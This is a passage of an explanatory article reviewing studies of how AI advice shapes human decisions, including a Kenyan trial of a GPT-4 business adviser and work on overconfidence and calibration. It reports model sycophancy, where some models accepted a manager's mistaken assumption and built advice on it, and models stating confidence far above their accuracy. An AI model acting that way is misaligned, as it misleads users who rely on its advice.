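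If a wrong answer cost only $200, they would act in both cases, and the help would improve their average result from −$2 to +$16. Using a more general model, Sun and colleagues similarly conclude that help from a language model improves results when the reward depends only on being right, but can do harm when people also choose how much to stake.

People also follow a model when it is wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* describes three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI assistant. The researchers secretly controlled whether the assistant was right. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without an assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant made people more confident even after its errors.

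With effects of that size, an assistant would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time, because 25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625. Average accuracy can therefore rise even when people do much worse on the questions the assistant gets wrong. Rewarding people for each question and giving them feedback changed their scores but didn't eliminate the pattern, and many still followed wrong answers.

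AI advice can also lower confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment in which 440 people received a computer recommendation that disagreed with their own judgement. Their confidence fell when the advice was presented as coming from AI, and it fell more among those who rejected it. This is compatible with the results of Sun and colleagues, who averaged over cases where the model agreed with people and cases where it didn't. People probably become more confident when a model agrees with them and less confident when it disagrees, so a model that agrees too readily is a particular problem.

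### Trust among people who make bigger decisions

Managers may be more inclined than their staff to defer to a model. In a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, a third of the managers and executives trusted it over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of other employees (Batchelder, 2026, *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*). The survey can't show whether that trust was misplaced, since some of the managers and executives may use AI mainly for tasks it does well.

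In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) had language models forecast short-term share returns from past ones. The returns of individual shares tend to reverse, but the models forecast that recent trends would continue. Their forecasts were too optimistic on average, and the ranges they gave around them were too narrow. An investor who trusted both the forecasts and the ranges would tend to buy too much of a share that had just risen.

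Testing whether a chatbot usually makes forecasts worse requires forecasts for many shares over many months. Suppose 300 executives forecast one company's share price for the next month, half of them after using a chatbot. If the chatbot made its users more optimistic, their forecasts would look worse than the others' after a fall in the price and better after a large rise. The experiment could show that the chatbot changed the forecasts, but it would provide little evidence about whether chatbots usually make them worse, because every forecast would be scored against the same price movement.

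### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) followed 640 small businesses in Kenya, including poultry farms and fast-food stalls, from getting advice to seeing the results. Studies with puzzles and forecasts leave out most of that process. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year.

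In 2023, the researchers gave 322 randomly chosen owners access to a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one. The other 318 owners got links to business training guides, which people rarely use. The researchers then surveyed all the owners four times over about two months and combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index.

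The adviser had no detectable effect on average. The estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But the average combined two quite different results. Businesses that had been below the median before the trial did worse with the adviser, and those above the median appeared to do better. The estimates changed somewhat as the researchers revised the paper:

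| Version | Weaker businesses | Stronger businesses | Gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 working paper | about 8% worse | just over 15% better | 0.27 |
| Later draft | nearly 10% worse | over 15% better | nearly 0.25 |
| Final version | nearly 10% worse | over 15% better | over 0.20 |

The later draft of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* and the final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, also make a weaker claim about the stronger businesses, which "may have benefited". This caution is justified because, after correcting for multiple tests in the final version's appendix, Otis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 for the harm to weaker businesses and 0.09 for the benefit to stronger ones. The evidence that the adviser harmed some owners is therefore better than the evidence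 that it helped others. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the same researchers' article about the trial in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the 15% gain without this caveat.

Splitting a sample into subgroups after finding no average effect is a common way to get a chance result. Here the researchers had registered the split by performance in advance, along with splits by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT. Gender and earlier use made no detectable difference, and the split by performance was still significant after a correction for all three.

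### Choosing among the suggestions

The reason for the split is less certain than the split itself. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought that weaker owners had asked for help with harder tasks. Later analysis didn't support this. Weaker and stronger owners sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics. The researchers also trained a program to predict which group an owner belonged to, and it did no better than guessing, whether it used the owner's questions or the adviser's replies.

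The owners did make different changes to their businesses. Among weaker owners without the adviser, 41% mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes. The adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Among stronger owners it had no clear effect on discounts and advertising, but they described more specific changes. One rented out gaming accessories in a cybercafe, and another found a different source of power for use during blackouts.

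Similar advice could produce opposite results, depending on which suggestions an owner follows. Suppose the adviser suggests a discount that would lower profit by 10%, advertising that would lower it by 5%, and a new product that would raise it by 15%. An owner who picks at random will break even on average. One who recognises the best idea gains 15%, and one who chooses the discount because it is easiest loses 10%. The average owner in the trial received about 24 suggestions, so owners had many chances to choose badly.

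Otis and colleagues conclude that strong performers have the judgement to filter advice and weak performers lack it. That is plausible, but they measured past revenue and profit, not judgement. Stronger businesses may also have had more cash, better locations or more loyal customers, which could make a new product easier to try. Some of the harm might have been temporary, because advertising can take longer than two months to pay for itself. The trial also used a 2023 model, and a current one might give better suggestions.

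If the researchers are right, the people who most need advice are the least able to tell which parts of it to ignore. The researchers had warned everyone with the adviser that it might give wrong or unhelpful advice and that they should think carefully about what to use, but this didn't prevent the harm. They had also explained that a good question includes details, such as the size of a farm and what was hurting its crops, but the average question was only about 14 words long. A question that short could hardly have included enough information to judge whether a particular shop could afford a discount.

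A small study of group forecasts fits the idea that people need some knowledge to benefit from AI help. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) had AI agents join groups discussing sports forecasts. The agents improved forecasts that involved choosing between two teams. They didn't help on over-or-under questions, where the groups did worse than the betting odds implied they should, and the researchers suspect this was because people were largely guessing. In 89% of responses to a survey afterwards, participants said that business teams would want such agents, so people may approve of an assistant without knowing where it helps.

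Otis and colleagues suggest giving an AI adviser the business owner's accounts, adding checklists and warnings about tactics that cut profit margins, and referring important decisions to a human expert. These ideas are reasonable given the results, but the trial didn't test any of them. A warning about a specific discount would at least be more useful than a general reminder that AI can make mistakes.

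### Vague requests and mistaken instructions

The user can also steer the model towards bad advice. A manager might write, "Use the strategy that worked in the last crisis," without saying which crisis, or ask how much to cut prices when high prices aren't the reason sales fell. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken view.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested both problems in Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 30 business scenarios. Each model looked for ambiguities in the request, and human experts settled them before the model gave its recommendation.

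Settling the ambiguities improved the advice on decisions of every kind, from daily operations to long-term strategy. The largest gain was in keeping to the constraints in the request, since a model can follow a budget limit more reliably once it's clear what the limit covers. An automated judge, which the researchers had checked against people, scored qualities such as how practical and well justified the advice was, but not whether the decisions would have worked.

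Some models challenged the mistaken assumption in the manager's instructions, while others accepted it and based their advice on it. Clearing up ambiguity wouldn't solve this, since a mistaken instruction can be clear. If the bag shop's sales fell because roadworks blocked the street, the best reply to "How much should I cut prices to bring customers back?" is to question the request, even though it is unambiguous. A model that only recommends a 15% cut also seems to confirm that prices caused the drop in sales.

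The same owner could ask, "Sales fell by a fifth in March. What could explain that, and how would I check?" This doesn't reveal which explanation the owner prefers, so the model has nothing to agree with. But the owner would only think to ask this if they suspected their first explanation might be wrong, and the people who most need a challenge may be the least likely to ask for one. Ozturk Birim and colleagues therefore want a person to check how the model handles flawed assumptions as a fixed step.

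### Writing down an estimate first

One common suggestion is that people should record their own estimate before they see the model's. This keeps the two estimates separate, and it lets people see how far the model moved them:

weight on the model = (final estimate − own estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − own estimate)

Suppose the owner writes down a 40% chance that a second shop will make a profit in its first year, the chatbot gives 80%, and the owner settles on 60%. The owner has moved 20 of the 40 percentage points toward the chatbot's answer, giving it a weight of 50%. Ozturk Birim and colleagues cite studies in which managers gave algorithmic advice a weight of 25% to 30%, which would have moved the owner only to between 50% and 52%. An owner with no particular reason to trust the chatbot can at least notice the difference and reconsider.

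Separate estimates from a person and a model may be useful. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, people's confidence and the models' confidence were almost unrelated across questions, with a correlation of 0.08. People were often unsure about questions on which a model was at least as sure as usual, so each could sometimes make up for the other's weakness.

But recording an estimate first isn't enough to prevent overconfidence. Everyone in that experiment did so, and their overconfidence still doubled or nearly tripled after they saw the model's input. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the model's answer straight away, so the results can't show whether answering first reduced the effect. Answering first could also make people stubborn. Those who started out confident hardly moved, even though people who feel completely sure on such questions are wrong about 19% of the time.

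### Wording that matches the model's reliability

The evidence for changing the wording is better. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people overestimated less and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

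This works only if the confidence behind the wording is reasonably accurate. Sun and colleagues showed people the models' own stated confidence, which was far too high. Seeing it added another 3.4 points of overconfidence compared with seeing the answer alone, and did not significantly improve accuracy.

Even when a model stated only 80% to 90% confidence, its answer made people more overconfident without making them more accurate, probably because such answers were hardly better than a coin toss. When the better models stated 100% confidence, they were right 80% to 86% of the time. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by around 25 points for every 10-point drop in confidence, so an answer with 90% confidence would be right only about 55% to 61% of the time, though most people would take "90% sure" as strong support.

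A developer could use the model's past answers to recalibrate its confidence figure before showing it to anyone. Asking a chatbot to sound less certain is no substitute, because a caveat on every answer doesn't show which ones to check.

### Keeping a record of outcomes

A record of forecasts and results lets a user measure the model's reliability directly. How long the record has to be depends on the size of the error. If a model's answers are right a share p of the time, and its stated confidence is too high by d, the number of cases needed to see this fairly clearly is roughly

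n = 4 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

This makes the gap about twice the typical chance variation. For a model that estimates 70% when the true rate is 35%, the formula gives about eight cases. For people who feel 84% sure but are right 72% of the time, it gives 56. A shop that forecasts deliveries every week could collect that many in a year or so, but a person deciding whether to open a shop will rarely make that decision often enough. The cases also have to be fairly independent, so thirty forecasts about the same share in the same month count for little more than one.

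People show little sign of learning this from experience alone. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, people still followed a faulty assistant even when they got feedback after each puzzle. Sun and colleagues cite research on managers who stayed overconfident and learned little over time. Neither result shows whether keeping a written record would work better, though it might, because people would rely less on selective memory.

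A record of results can also mislead when an AI gives advice rather than forecasts. In the Kenyan trial, the average monthly profit of owners without the adviser rose 28%, from 20,097 shillings in the surveys before the trial to 25,699 in those after it. An owner with the adviser whose profit rose by 18% might well have credited the AI, even though average profit rose more among owners without it. The researchers could see the harm because they had a comparison group.

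A shop owner can sometimes test a chatbot's advice with a small experiment. If the chatbot recommends a discount on bags, the owner could discount half of the designs, chosen at random, and compare their profit with that of the other half. Customers may switch from full-price designs to discounted ones, which would make the discount look better than it is, so the owner should also check whether total profit went up.
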